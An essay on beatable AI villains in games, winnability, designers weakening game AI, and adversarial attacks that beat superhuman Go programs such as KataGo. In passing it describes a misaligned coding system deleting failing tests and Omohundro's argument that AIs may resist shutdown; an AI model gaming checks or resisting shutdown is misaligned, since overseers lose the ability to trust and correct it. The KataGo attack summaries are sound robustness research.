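# Beatable AI antagonists in video games, and what they teach about misaligned AI

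## Bosses and hostile AIs in video games

Many video games cast an artificial intelligence as the villain. A computer that runs a space station, a laboratory or an army turns on the people around it, and the player has to stop it. With enough skill and effort, the player usually can, because most video games are winnable. Researchers who study the dangers of real AI worry instead about a machine that nobody could stop once it was running. *Horizon Zero Dawn*, in which a young huntress saves the world from a rogue AI, has sold more than 24 million copies, and some of its players may well have first met the idea of a dangerous AI there.

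A win condition is the state of play that a game's rules count as victory, such as checkmate in chess. In a video game it may be a high enough score, an escape from a building or the death of a particular enemy. That enemy is often a boss, an enemy much stronger than the ordinary ones that the player fights at the climax of a level or game. Bosses tend to be bigger than earlier enemies and survive more hits, and the player generally has to work out which attacks to dodge and where to strike. The final boss is often the story's main antagonist, though in *Conker's Bad Fur Day* it is the villain's alien pet. Defeating the final boss usually ends the game. Many games, especially puzzle and racing games, have no bosses.

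The first video game boss was the Gold Dragon in *dnd* (1975), a role-playing game for the PLATO computer system. The player wins by fetching an orb from a series of dungeons, but has to kill the dragon guarding it first. Arcade games took up the idea in 1980, when *Phoenix*, for instance, ended with an attack on a giant mothership. *Kung-Fu Master* (1984) established the pattern of one boss at the end of each level, adapted from *Game of Death*, a film in which Bruce Lee climbs a pagoda and fights a different opponent on every floor. It also showed each boss's remaining health on a meter, so players could see how close they were to winning. In 1994, the games journalist Scorpia estimated that about 98 per cent of role-playing video games had the same plot, in which the heroes fight small creatures until they are strong enough to fight "Foozle", a stock name for a final villain who exists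 only so that the game can end.

### Three things called AI

People who write about games use "AI" for different things. Game AI is the code that controls a game's computer opponents, whether they are rival cars, zombies or anything else. A hostile AI is a character, a fictional artificial intelligence that acts against the player or humanity. Real AI systems, such as chatbots and programs that write software, operate outside fiction.

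A game can use elaborate game AI to portray an antagonist that is not an AI. In the horror game *Alien: Isolation*, the antagonist is an animal, a single alien that hunts the player through a space station. The game's technical director, Clive Gratton, told the magazine PC Gamer that software first goes over the level and marks places worth searching. The code then puts the alien into the level with settings for how fast to search, where, and within what radius. An alien that has not spotted the player searches a large area slowly, while one that has just seen the player run into a room searches that room far more thoroughly. Gratton's team also decided not to let the alien cheat. It actually travels through the ventilation shafts, and if the player can hear it close by, there is a better chance that it can hear the player.

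SHODAN, the computer villain of *System Shock*, is the reverse case. In the story its mind is beyond any human's, but the developers scripted most of its behaviour by hand, using recorded taunts and events triggered when the player reaches a certain point. PC Gamer could only imagine a SHODAN that decided for itself to lock doors, switch off gravity or drain the air from a room. Because SHODAN's cleverness comes from its writers and its difficulty depends on the designers' choices, fighting a fictional AI like this doesn't test what a real one could do.

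A chess program is both a real AI system and a game opponent, but people wouldn't call it a villain. It only makes moves, and according to PC Gamer, a villain needs a clear identity, a motive, and enough cunning to deceive the player.

### The machines themselves

Practical reasons help explain why so many game villains are computers. In a first-person game the hero is often silent and barely characterized, which leaves the villain to supply most of the personality, as PC Gamer observed of *System Shock* and *Portal*. A voice over a loudspeaker also takes less work to produce than an animated character. Valve, the company behind *Portal*, had neither the time nor the staff to animate human characters, so one of its writers used lines read by a text-to-speech program instead. Test players grew attached to the voice. A computer that runs the building can also watch and obstruct the player everywhere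 without entering the room. The designers of *System Shock* were thinking of themselves when they created SHODAN, who comments on the player's progress much as the person running a tabletop role-playing game comments on the players.

Five of these characters come up again and again in discussions of the subject.

In *System Shock* (1994), an AI called SHODAN runs a research and mining station orbiting Saturn. After the player's character, a hacker, removes its ethical constraints, SHODAN comes to believe that it is a god, kills most of the crew and prepares to attack Earth. The hacker then has to stop it.

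AM, in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1995), began as an American war computer, absorbed its Russian and Chinese counterparts, and killed nearly all of humanity out of hatred for its makers. It has kept five people alive for 109 years to torture them. Most of the game's seven endings go badly for the player.

In *Portal* (2007), GLaDOS guides the player through test chambers in a deserted laboratory and promises cake at the end. It has already killed the scientists who built it, and when the tests are over it tries to drop the player into a fire, which leads to the game's only boss fight.

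The Reapers, in the *Mass Effect* trilogy (2007 to 2012), are a fleet of sentient starships that return every fifty thousand years to harvest the galaxy's advanced civilisations. Another machine, the Catalyst, made them after its creators told it to preserve organic life at any cost. The writers present them as nearly unstoppable.

HADES, in *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), is part of a larger AI that scientists built to bring life back to a dead Earth. Its job was to clear the planet for another try if the first attempt failed. A signal of unknown origin frees it after the attempt has succeeded, and the heroine has to reach it with an override device before it wipes out all life.

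Recent games still use beatable AI antagonists. In Capcom's *Pragmata*, released in April 2026, an AI called IDUS runs a mining outpost on the Moon and sends its robots to kill a visiting engineer. The engineer and a friendly android shut it down, then discover that IDUS was trying to contain something worse. The game sold more than two million copies in 16 days. *Virtue and a Sledgehammer*, from later the same year, seems closer to current events. MacIntyre (2026) introduced the game in *Virtue And A Sledgehammer Declares War On AI* by suggesting that saving everyone might take a sledgehammer and a march on the nearest data centre.

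### Misalignment, superintelligence and indifference

AM acts out of hatred, and SHODAN out of contempt for human beings. The worry about real systems starts with misalignment, which does not require malice. A misaligned AI is one whose goals or behaviour depart from what its makers or users intend. For example, a coding system asked to make a piece of software pass its tests might delete the tests that fail, which satisfies the literal request without achieving its purpose. Among the game villains, the Catalyst comes closest to this. Its creators wanted living species preserved, and it preserves them by harvesting whole civilisations and storing their genetic material in Reapers. SHODAN also meets the definition, but only after a human being has tampered with it.

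A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system would qualify if it surpassed the best human specialists in physics, law, programming, persuasion and military planning all at once. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess. An AI can be misaligned without being superintelligent, like the system that deleted the tests, and a superintelligence might do exactly what its makers hoped. Safety researchers fear an AI that is both superintelligent and misaligned.

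In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) reviewed the debate for policy makers and concluded that nearly all careful writers on superintelligence reject the robot uprising of the *Terminator* films. The danger they describe is a machine that is indifferent to people. They reason that malice is a human emotion, and that people who expect it to appear unprompted in a machine are projecting themselves onto it. A machine could do great harm without malice if its goal left out human welfare and it was competent enough to pursue that goal on a large scale.

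The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined well-meaning programmers making one big mistake in a superintelligence's goals, so that its highest aim is to make paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and people die because it builds the factories where they live. Eden compares this with how humans treat other species. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without setting out to, and road builders do not hesitate to destroy an anthill on the route of a motorway. On this view, the weaker party's interests are likely to count for less as the gap in intelligence widens.

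These thought experiments and analogies are limited as evidence. The sea mink shows that a capable species can destroy another without hating it, but not that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people, which depends on what its makers manage to build into it. One step in the argument also looks weaker now than it did in 2016. Today's language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing and can reproduce human spite, so it is harder to be sure that machines will lack human traits. This does not undermine the central point, which is that machines could be very dangerous even without spite.

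The AI theorist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation may be a basic drive in advanced AI systems. Roughly, a system cannot make any more paperclips once it is switched off, and almost any other goal would also give it a reason to avoid being switched off. Eden points out that the argument depends on several assumptions about how the system works and the conditions it operates in. If those assumptions hold, an AI that is indifferent to people might still end up fighting them, and people might find it hard to distinguish from a hostile one.

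Whether an AI hates people or is indifferent to them makes a large difference to a storyteller. AM's five prisoners are alive because AM hates them, and without them the game would have no heroes. SHODAN's designers wanted players to loathe it for interfering with them personally, so it had to take an interest in them. Hatred gives the villain a reason to talk to the hero, keep the hero around and turn up for a last confrontation. Bostrom's paperclip maker has no such reason. If it also planned better than all its opponents, it might never give them an opening, and a game designer would have to invent one so that players could finish the game. If a game has to be winnable, what does it teach players about an AI that people may not be able to beat?

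## Does a winnable game need a beatable enemy?

Most games with an AI villain let the player defeat it, and a short argument suggests that their designers have no alternative:

1. Players must be able to win.
2. Winning means overcoming the game's main obstacle.
3. In a game about a hostile AI, the main obstacle is the AI.
4. So the player must be able to beat the AI.

People play games that they cannot win, and even in a winnable game a player can get past an enemy without defeating it. Both facts count against the argument that beatable AIs are a side effect of making games. If that argument were right, a designer who wanted to show an AI that nobody could stop would have to use another medium, such as a novel.

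### Do players have to be able to win?

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known definition of playing a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978): "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Mitchell points out in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that game scholars often quote that phrase but seldom discuss the rest of the book. In Suits's longer definition, players try to bring about some state of affairs using only the means that the rules allow. The rules forbid more efficient means, and the players accept this because otherwise there would be no game. For example, marathon runners try to reach the finish line on foot, although a taxi would be faster.

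Under Suits's definition of a game, players must try to achieve a goal, but they need not be able to achieve it. A weak chess player facing a world champion is still playing chess. Suits also recognised games that people can lose but never win. Two people trying to keep a ping-pong ball in the air for as long as possible, for example, can only delay dropping it.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a better case for winnability in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). Nguyen observes that in ordinary life, people's abilities often fall far short of their tasks, or the tasks are dull. Nobody designed cancer to suit the abilities of the researchers trying to cure it. A game designer, by contrast, chooses the goal, the player's abilities and the obstacles together, and can make the abilities barely sufficient. Nguyen thinks this fit is one of the main pleasures of games. An AI that no human could beat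 would seem to rule it out.

Nguyen does not think players need to win, though. Many people take up the goal of winning only because they enjoy the struggle, and Nguyen calls this striving play. Nguyen plays racquetball against a spouse and tries hard to win every match, but would turn down free lessons, because a big gap in skill would spoil the game for both of them. In Twister, players have to try to keep their balance, but the fun comes when they fall over. These players still have to care about the goal while they play, and most people would find it hard to care about a goal they knew was hopeless.

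The game scholar Jesper Juul reaches a similar view by asking why people play games when they dislike failing and games make them fail. In *The Art of Failure*, excerpted in Salon's *Video games make us all losers!* (2013), Juul answers that a game makes players feel inadequate but implicitly promises that they can fix this if they keep trying. Good games offer a fair chance, which the rest of the world doesn't promise. Juul got stuck in *Patapon* when a small army kept burning to death in a desert, and couldn't tell whether the problem was the timing, the sequence of buttons or something else. An online search showed that the solution was a rain miracle, which Juul did not remember hearing of, and that many other players had got stuck there too. Juul blamed the design and put the game away for months. *Patapon* was winnable, so a game only has to seem unfair for a player to give up on it.

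*Fear of Failing?* (Juul, 2009) describes an experiment in which 85 people played a small game online, a cross between *Pac-Man* and *Snake*, and rated it. Players who lost some lives and then finished rated it higher than those who never finished or who finished without losing a life. Destructoid, reporting on a talk by Juul, gave the ratings as 5 out of 10 for the first group and 4 for the other two. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A firmer result was that players who blamed their own mistakes rated the game higher than players who said it was too hard. Most of the 85 were men who played games a great deal. The game could also be finished, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to one that nobody could finish.

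Commercial considerations also favour letting players win. Jason Kapalka of PopCap, which makes simple games for a wide audience, has said that no such game ever failed for being too easy. Juul quotes this remark and disputes it. When the studio Gamelab made the opening levels of *Shopmania* very easy, testers asked whether they could skip the tutorial. With expensive games, the worry is that players will feel powerless. The game designer Andrea Phillips argued in Strange Horizons that nobody will pay sixty dollars and spend 20 to 200 hours to feel like a bit player. This is a designer's judgement rather than sales data, and it fits horror games badly, since people buy those to feel helpless, but it seems to describe how many big studios think.

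In the arcades of 1980, unwinnable games made more commercial sense. A machine earned money each time somebody started a game, and a quest that good players could complete would have left them with little reason to come back. In Atari's *Missile Command*, the player fires defensive missiles at nuclear warheads that are falling on a group of cities. The warheads keep coming until the last city is destroyed, and then the screen shows an explosion and the words THE END, which MobyGames' *Missile Command* credits to a suggestion by the senior Atari engineer Steve Calfee. Skilled players can last longer and beat one another's scores, but they can't save the cities for good. According to *Missile Command (1980) Disassembly*, an analysis of the game's code, players in marathon contests earn an extra city every 10,000 points, and a single game can last two or three days.

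Some designers argue a point by making a game unwinnable. In Gonzalo Frasca's *September 12th*, which Nguyen describes, the player bombs terrorists in an unnamed Middle Eastern town. The bombs kill civilians and the number of terrorists goes up, so a player who gives up in disgust has understood the game's argument.

So players need something to try for, and usually some sign that playing better makes a difference, but they don't always need a victory. However, long games that tell a story generally promise an ending the player can reach, and most games with AI villains are of this kind. It is reasonable to grant that the player must be able to win these games.

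### Winning without beating anyone

A player can overcome an obstacle without defeating it, just as a hurdler clears hurdles and leaves them standing. The argument for beatable AIs depends on reading "overcome" as "defeat". Suits separated winning from the goal that a player pursues, which people can describe without mentioning any game. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, he adds that winning makes sense only in terms of a particular game. The goal might be to kill an enemy or to reach an exit, and the designer decides which counts as a win.

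The main obstacle in a game about a hostile AI also may not be the AI. The game designer Frank Lantz points out that Bowser, the monster Mario fights in Nintendo's games, is a subroutine, a part of the rules drawn as a monster, rather than another player. An AI villain is usually spread across many such parts of the game. A player who is up against a station computer spends most of the time dealing with locked doors, robots and ammunition shortages, which the writers blame on the computer. The player could get past all of these and leave the computer running.

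A designer could build a winnable game without giving the player a way to stop the AI. Suppose an AI controls a space station and wants everyone aboard dead. The player might win by reaching a shuttle, or by keeping the crew alive until a rescue ship arrives. If the AI is about to attack Earth, the player might only have to delay it until people there have taken shelter. If the station is already lost, the player might win by working out what went wrong and sending the explanation home.

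Games without an enemy to defeat already exist. In *Sign*, a role-playing game that Nguyen admires, players take the roles of deaf children in 1970s Nicaragua who invented a sign language together. Each player has a private truth to convey, such as a fear of growing up like their parents, and must do so in silence, making up signs along the way. They succeed when someone else understands. *Journey*, which Phillips offers as an alternative to shooting games, gives players a light to shine at one another where most games would give them a gun. It was a large commercial success.

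Even the hero can fail while the player succeeds. Juul distinguishes real failure, where a person fails at a game, from fictional failure, where a character fails. The two normally go together, but a player can complete *Red Dead Redemption* only by letting its hero die to save his family. Similarly, a player could do everything a game required and watch the AI take over the world in the final scene.

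In this report, a beatable opponent is one that the player can destroy, disable or force to give up. An AI whose prisoners have all escaped has lost in the sense that it wanted to kill them and failed, but if it still runs the station, it is unbeaten and can try again with the next crew. Still, no player can reach a goal that the AI is both determined and able to block. An unbeaten AI in a winnable game must therefore either lack some ability it needs to stop the player or not care what the player is doing.

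### Two opponents in *Alien: Isolation*

In *Alien: Isolation* (2014), the player faces an alien that weapons cannot kill and a computer they cannot reason with. The player controls Amanda Ripley, the daughter of the heroine of the 1979 film *Alien*. She travels to Sevastopol, a remote space station, to collect the flight recorder from her missing mother's ship, and finds the alien loose on the station.

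Many games have a monster that is briefly invincible, but the alien hunts the player for most of the game. In *Should the Monster Play Fair?*, Švelch calls it a rare example of a recurring enemy that the player cannot defeat. Ripley can distract it or drive it away for a time. TechRadar's *Design nightmare* lists the player's options as running, hiding and dying. The player has to cross the station and complete a series of tasks without getting caught.

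The designers had to make the game winnable without making the alien seem tame. The game's technical director told PC Gamer that the alien really does move through the vents. A second program, the Director, always tracks the player's position and keeps what the developers call a menace gauge. When the gauge has stayed low for a set time, the Director sends the alien the player's rough location. The alien then has to search the area using simulated sight and hearing. If it finds nothing, it goes back into the ceiling, and the player can get on with the task. If the alien always had the Director's information, the game would be close to impossible.

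The hostile AI in the game is APOLLO, the computer that runs Sevastopol station. The company Weyland-Yutani wants the alien and has instructed APOLLO to protect it at all costs. Ripley lures the alien into a remote part of the station, which the local marshal then ejects into space. According to the fan encyclopedia Fandom, APOLLO then classes every human on board as a threat to the creature, and its androids start killing them. An android allied with Ripley dies opening the way to APOLLO's core, where she tells APOLLO that the alien has gone and that it can stop. APOLLO refuses because "scheduled reactor scans are unverified", and the reactor does contain a nest of aliens.

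The player never gets APOLLO to change course. Ripley purges the reactor to destroy the nest, and the story moves on. By the definitions used here, APOLLO is hostile without being clearly misaligned, because it is doing what its owners wanted rather than what the people on the station want.

ACMI's *Alien: Isolation*, an Australian screen culture museum's page on the game, describes the full ending. Another character overloads the reactor of a nearby ship, the explosion wrecks the equipment that keeps Sevastopol in orbit, and the station starts to sink into the planet below with APOLLO still on board. Ripley reaches the ship that brought her, but an alien has got there too. It corners her in the airlock, and she ejects them both into space. The game ends with her drifting in her suit as a searchlight shines on her.

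This ending makes the game a less pure example than it first appears. The plot gets rid of several aliens, and presumably APOLLO too, but only at points the writers fixed in advance, which the player can't bring forward by fighting well. The station falls because of something another character did. Players get better at staying alive near something they can't kill.

Less than four weeks after the game's release, a mod removed the alien for players who found it too difficult or annoying. Other players mocked this, but some fans of the film were delighted and wandered around the station as if it were a museum of the 1979 set. If the whole game had built up to killing the alien, removing it would have left them very little to do.

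### Winnable, beatable, fair and hard

Many players complained about the alien, but mostly not because they couldn't kill it. Švelch gathered discussions from three internet forums and analysed 42 posts closely. Players who thought the alien unfair complained mainly that it seemed to know where they were, seemed to teleport, and never went far away, as if it were on a tether. They were partly right. The Director does give the alien hints, and the code does limit how far it strays, but according to the developers it teleports only twice, to appear in scripted scenes. Other players replied that monsters aren't supposed to be fair. Švelch chose posts about the alien's behaviour, so they don't show what the average player thought, but they do show that people can call an enemy unfair without wanting to be able to kill it.

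"Winnable" describes a game, and "beatable" describes an opponent. *Alien: Isolation* is winnable, even though the player cannot beat the alien that stalks Ripley around the station. *Missile Command* is not winnable. GLaDOS is beatable, because the player of *Portal* destroys it in the last fight.

"Fair" has at least two meanings. Designers and scholars tend to mean that enough practice will make a player good enough to overcome the game's challenges. The annoyed players on the forums meant that an opponent should know only what it can see and hear, and should move about as a physical creature would. A rival car in a racing game often fails this second test. Many racing games speed up the computer's cars when they fall behind and slow them down when they are in front, to keep the race close. Such a car is beatable and, by the standard of the forums, a cheat. KataGo, a program that plays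 the board game Go, is the other way round. It sees the same board as its human opponent and follows the same rules, and in ordinary play it is better than any human. (Lantz, writing in 2024, pointed out that even a mediocre amateur could beat it with an odd trick.)

Difficulty is a matter of degree and depends on who is playing. *Dark Souls II* is hard, and its obscure rules and constant deaths have driven some players away, as boundary 2 online notes, but persistent players finish it. An easy game can also have an unbeatable enemy. For example, a game for small children might include an invincible giant that walks so slowly that anyone can go around it.

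People who say a game's villain has to be beatable often mean that players need Juul's fair chance, the assurance that practice will pay off. That is a sensible thing to want, but it only requires that players have a chance of reaching the goal. *Alien: Isolation* gives them one without letting them kill the alien that hunts them.

### Why designers usually let the player beat the AI

A winnable game needs a goal that the player can reach despite the enemy. The player doesn't have to be able to defeat the AI, and designers who allow it usually do so for reasons of genre, drama and convenience.

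The *Alien* series shows how much depends on genre, because its designers have used the same monster in both ways. Games before *Alien: Isolation* gave the player guns and filled the corridors with what MCV/Develop's *Develop speaks to creative lead Alistair Hope on making the 'perfect organism'* calls "bullet sponge" aliens, which take many shots to kill. One of these games was *Aliens: Colonial Marines*, a shooter that failed with critics and buyers in 2013. Alistair Hope, who led the work on *Alien: Isolation*, wanted to get back to the first film. In PC Gamer's *The making of Alien: Isolation*, he says that nobody watching it imagines there is a locker somewhere with a big gun that will solve the crew's problems. A shooter needs such a gun, because the player has spent hours learning to shoot and expects to use that skill on the last enemy. A hostile AI in a shooter therefore tends to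 have something the player can shoot.

The dramatic reason is that players like to be heroes. Phillips complains that big-budget games nearly always show one person, or a small group, saving the day by force. Even in *Mass Effect*, which critics have praised for its moral choices, the player can build a consensus only after shooting a few hundred aliens or robots. Players also strongly want to answer back after an AI has insulted them for ten hours, and escaping from it may feel like letting it go unpunished.

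Defeat is also convenient for developers. A program can easily check whether an enemy's health has reached zero, and the player can follow the same number on a meter. Checking whether a player has understood something is much harder. *Sign* leaves that to its players, and under a rule that Nguyen added, they never find out whether they understood one another. An enemy that the player can't remove also takes more work, because it has to stay interesting for the whole game, while a boss has to be interesting for only one fight. Some reviewers of *Alien: Isolation* found the alien's visits repetitive.

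Publishers may also see an undefeatable enemy as a risk. Sales of *Alien: Isolation* disappointed its publisher, Sega, which did not order a sequel at the time. Švelch thought this might have put other companies off powerful recurring enemies, but admitted that nobody could say how much the alien was to blame. Reviews were mixed at first, but the game's standing has since risen, and BFI's *Alien Isolation 10th anniversary* describes it as a masterclass in horror design. In June 2026 Creative Assembly, the studio that made it, announced a sequel, *Alien: Isolation 2*. *Alien: Isolation sequel finally gets full reveal* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that the alien will again be invincible. The sequel still had no release date in November, according to Adam (2026), in *Alien: Isolation 2*.

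## Weak points and opponents built to lose

A designer who wants players to beat a boss has to make sure they can work out how. Most bosses would win a straight fight, so designers give them a weak point, which is a place, moment or habit that lets the player hurt them. It might be a glowing panel on a robot's back, or the second when a dragon draws breath before it spits fire. In stories about AI, it is often a switch or a code.

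### How to make a robot lose

*Pragmata*, the 2026 game about an engineer on a lunar base run by a hostile AI, shows the technique clearly because bullets alone do little to its robots. The player simultaneously controls Hugh, the engineer, who shoots, and Diana, an android who hacks. When Hugh aims at a robot, a grid appears, and the player has to draw one unbroken line through its blue squares while the robot keeps attacking. According to PlayStation Blog's *Pragmata hands-on report*, a finished line damages the robot and temporarily disables its armour. A longer line disables the armour for longer, so the player has to choose between adding squares and dodging.

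The first boss is a robot called the Sector Guard. The advice in PC Gamer's *How to beat the Sector Guard in Pragmata* covers five conventions that appear in a great many boss fights:

1. The boss repeats itself. The Sector Guard's main attack is a dash at Hugh, and after seeing it once or twice the player knows what to expect.
2. It gives a warning, which designers call a telegraph. The Sector Guard crouches before it dashes, and this gives the player time to get out of the way.
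3. It is vulnerable for a while. A successful hack opens up the robot, and after enough damage it staggers and stops fighting for a moment.
4. The game marks the target. The hack opens a canister on the robot's back, which is the place to shoot. When the robot staggers, blue arrows appear around it to show that Hugh can walk up and fire an especially damaging shot.
5. The fight has phases. At half health the Sector Guard becomes more aggressive and starts launching rockets, so the player can tell that the attacks are working.

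When the robot gets its rockets in the second phase, the game helps offset them by giving Diana a new ability. It charges up as the player hacks, then freezes the boss and opens its weak spots. PC Gamer describes the whole fight as a tutorial for this ability. Earlier enemies are so feeble that players don't need to learn about weak spots until they fight the Sector Guard.

Some of this would make sense for a real machine. A heavy robot might have to crouch before it could spring forward, and real tanks have thinner armour at the back than at the front. But red circles appear on the ground wherever the Sector Guard's rockets are about to land, and no army would mark the landing spots for the people it was shelling. The circles and the blue arrows are messages from the designers to the player.

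Later bosses in *Pragmata* use variations of the same elements. One, the LunaDigger, tunnels underground, and Automaton's *Pragmata* guide advises players to watch for rumbling earth, which means it is about to leap. Its weak point is its mouth, which is hard to hit because the machine moves fast. The enormous robot at the end of a demo for journalists had several red shields that blocked hacking until Hugh shot them away. But the game saved progress on a half-finished hack, so a player could retreat from an attack and resume from the same square.

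The robots in *Pragmata* have armour that opens when hacked because Capcom wanted players to use both characters. In PlayStation Blog's *Pragmata interview*, the director, Yonghee Cho, says that winning a battle by shooting alone or hacking alone would have undermined the game's idea. In early prototypes the hacking started automatically, which was dull. When the team let players choose, many of them only used the guns. Capcom then regularly brought in new testers and adjusted the balance until hacking felt essential.

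*Warning Forever*, a free shooting game that the Japanese developer Hikoza T Ohkubo released in 2003, consists entirely of boss fights, and each boss adapts to how the player destroyed the previous one. If the player shot away the front section, the next boss has more armour at the front. If a certain kind of weapon hit the player's ship, the next boss is likely to carry more weapons of that kind. The player starts with 180 seconds, gains 30 for every boss destroyed and loses 20 for every ship lost.

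The bosses keep losing anyway. They adapt only between fights, so each one is prepared for the previous battle, and the player can attack it from another side. The extra armour only slows the player down, since the player's gun can still destroy the whole machine. The bosses can win if the player runs out of time, but Ohkubo gave them no way to become invincible.

### "Good" AI and "fun" AI

Designers also weaken enemies through the game AI, in ways the player cannot see. Soren Johnson, the lead designer and AI programmer of *Civilization IV*, discussed this in his talk *Playing to Lose*. In the *Civilization* games, the player builds an empire over thousands of years while the computer runs the rival empires.

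Announcing the talk, Johnson (2008) distinguished "good" AI from "fun" AI. A programmer who wants good AI treats it as the player's opponent and has it play to win. Fun AI is an extension of the game's design, there to give the player an enjoyable game, sometimes by losing. *Playing to Lose* (Baudry, 2011) reproduces the summary of a version of the talk that Johnson gave at Google in 2010, which includes the question "Do we even want the AI to win?"

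Chess programs are close to the good end of this range, and the rows of aliens in *Space Invaders* are close to the fun end. Johnson writes on *Playing to Lose*, his Designer Notes page for a recording of the talk, that *Civilization* falls somewhere in between, which makes its AI tricky to write. A viewer commenting on the page recalls one of Johnson's examples. A human player can take a technology from a rival in exchange for peace and then invade on the next turn. The rules permit this, but the computer's leaders don't do it to the player, who would find it exploitative and might take it for a bug. A program designed only to win would do it whenever it helped.

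Johnson also argued that *Civilization* could never have a "fair" difficulty level, meaning one where the AI plays the same game as the human. One reason may be that the computer's leaders are partly playing a role, with personalities that lead them to reward friends and pursue enemies even when a more detached player would not. A designer may let such leaders cheat to keep them competitive. Johnson called cheating "the bane of my existence for many years" and spent a long part of the talk on which cheats players will accept.

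The developer of a small strategy game called *Infected* described a more drastic solution in Tuts+'s *Making AI Fun*. The game's first computer opponent simply made the highest-scoring move each turn, with no regard for defence, but it still crushed new players, and they lost interest. The team weakened it several times, but it was still too strong, so they removed the AI from the first level and had the computer move at random. Some people still lost, but many more kept playing, and the team brought the original kind of AI back on higher levels. The article gives no figures, and the team may have changed other things at the same time, but it is plausible that more beginners kept playing because they could win.

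The same team had a different problem with a planned sequel. Its computer players attacked whoever offered the most points that turn, including players who were already losing, and people hated being attacked for no apparent reason. To make the game seem fair, the developers made the computer less likely to attack anyone who was behind or had just been attacked.

The article also warns against opponents that are too good, such as bots that have perfect reflexes or can see behind themselves. Players facing these bots look for a flaw in the program that gives them easy kills instead of learning to play well.

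### Programs that play to win

Some game-playing programs are not built to entertain their opponents. Google's DeepMind built one of these, AlphaGo, to play the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory. A player who surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it. Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the game offers a single reward at the end, for winning. A program that learns from this reward gains nothing by keeping the game close or giving its opponent a second chance.

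In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, then one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Nearly all the commentators said that no human would have played its 37th move in the second game. DeepMind's engineers found that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, and he lost the game.

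Lee's single victory was the only one by a human against AlphaGo in competition, according to CNN (2019). A later version, which taught itself the game, beat the earlier one by 100 games to none. Lee retired in 2019, explaining to the news agency Yonhap that even for the best human player in the world "there is an entity that cannot be defeated", in remarks carried by the South China Morning Post.

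Lee no longer saw in Go the fair chance that Juul thinks good games offer. He had won 18 world titles, but he did not believe that practice could make anyone the best at Go. DeepMind aimed to make AlphaGo as strong as possible.

A superior player can also choose to hold back. *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues, 2016) asks what games a superintelligence might play with people, and draws on existing games between unequal players. An adult who can play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, may draw or lose on purpose to keep a child interested. Go has a formal handicap system that gives the weaker player extra stones at the start. A superintelligence could beat people at any game of thought, but it might play at their level to entertain them.

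Isaksen and colleagues give one example that is very close to a boss fight. They start with parents who pretend to be monsters and chase their children, who enjoy being frightened by someone they trust. They then imagine a superintelligence staging the same game on a large scale, with city-devouring monsters that people have to defeat together. The superintelligence would make the monsters beatable because it wanted people to have a good time. Game designers make SHODAN and the Sector Guard beatable for the same reason.

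The comparison does not show that a real superintelligence would be so considerate. Adults let children win because they care about them, and Isaksen and colleagues stress that intelligence alone would not make a machine care. They also describe "domination games", such as bullfighting and hunting, in which the weaker side suffers and may have no choice about taking part. An AI whose original goal was to win as many games as possible might force everyone alive to play against it constantly. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, it would not need to be cruel to do so. Their argument rests on analogy, and they say they don't know what would motivate such a mind. But it does point out that a superior opponent is beatable only if it has some reason to let the other side win.

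### KataGo's blind spot

A superior opponent might also have a weakness that nobody intended. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, has one. It learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself, using a method similar to that of AlphaGo's successors. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, evaluates each position and suggests moves. KataGo then searches possible continuations before choosing a move. It plays better the more positions it examines, and with a few thousand per move it is far stronger than any human.

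In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and it learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could show KataGo's network any position and see how the network would respond, but it could not see the numbers inside the network. It began by playing randomly against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

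The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attack won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo when it played without search, but a simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped the attack completely.

The researchers then repeated the training against a version of KataGo with this rule, and found a more serious weakness. The attacker places a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own, and the attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but often detects the danger only one move before it loses the stones. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent.

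This attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, it lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. Human amateurs could beat the attacker, so it had not become a great Go player.

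People could learn the method as well. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then used the method without help from a computer. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

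Lee's phrase "entity that cannot be defeated" was therefore too strong for Go programs in general. A program could play better than every human and still have a blind spot that an amateur would not have.

KataGo's main developer, David Wu, began to train it against the attack in December 2022. A small fraction of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, started from positions in which the trick was already under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker won 47 per cent of games with a variation on the trick.

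Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more recent networks and two other defences. One was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo learned to stop an attacker and the attacker then learned to get past it. The other was a new Go program that used a different type of neural network, called a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type. They trained fresh attackers against each.

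| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
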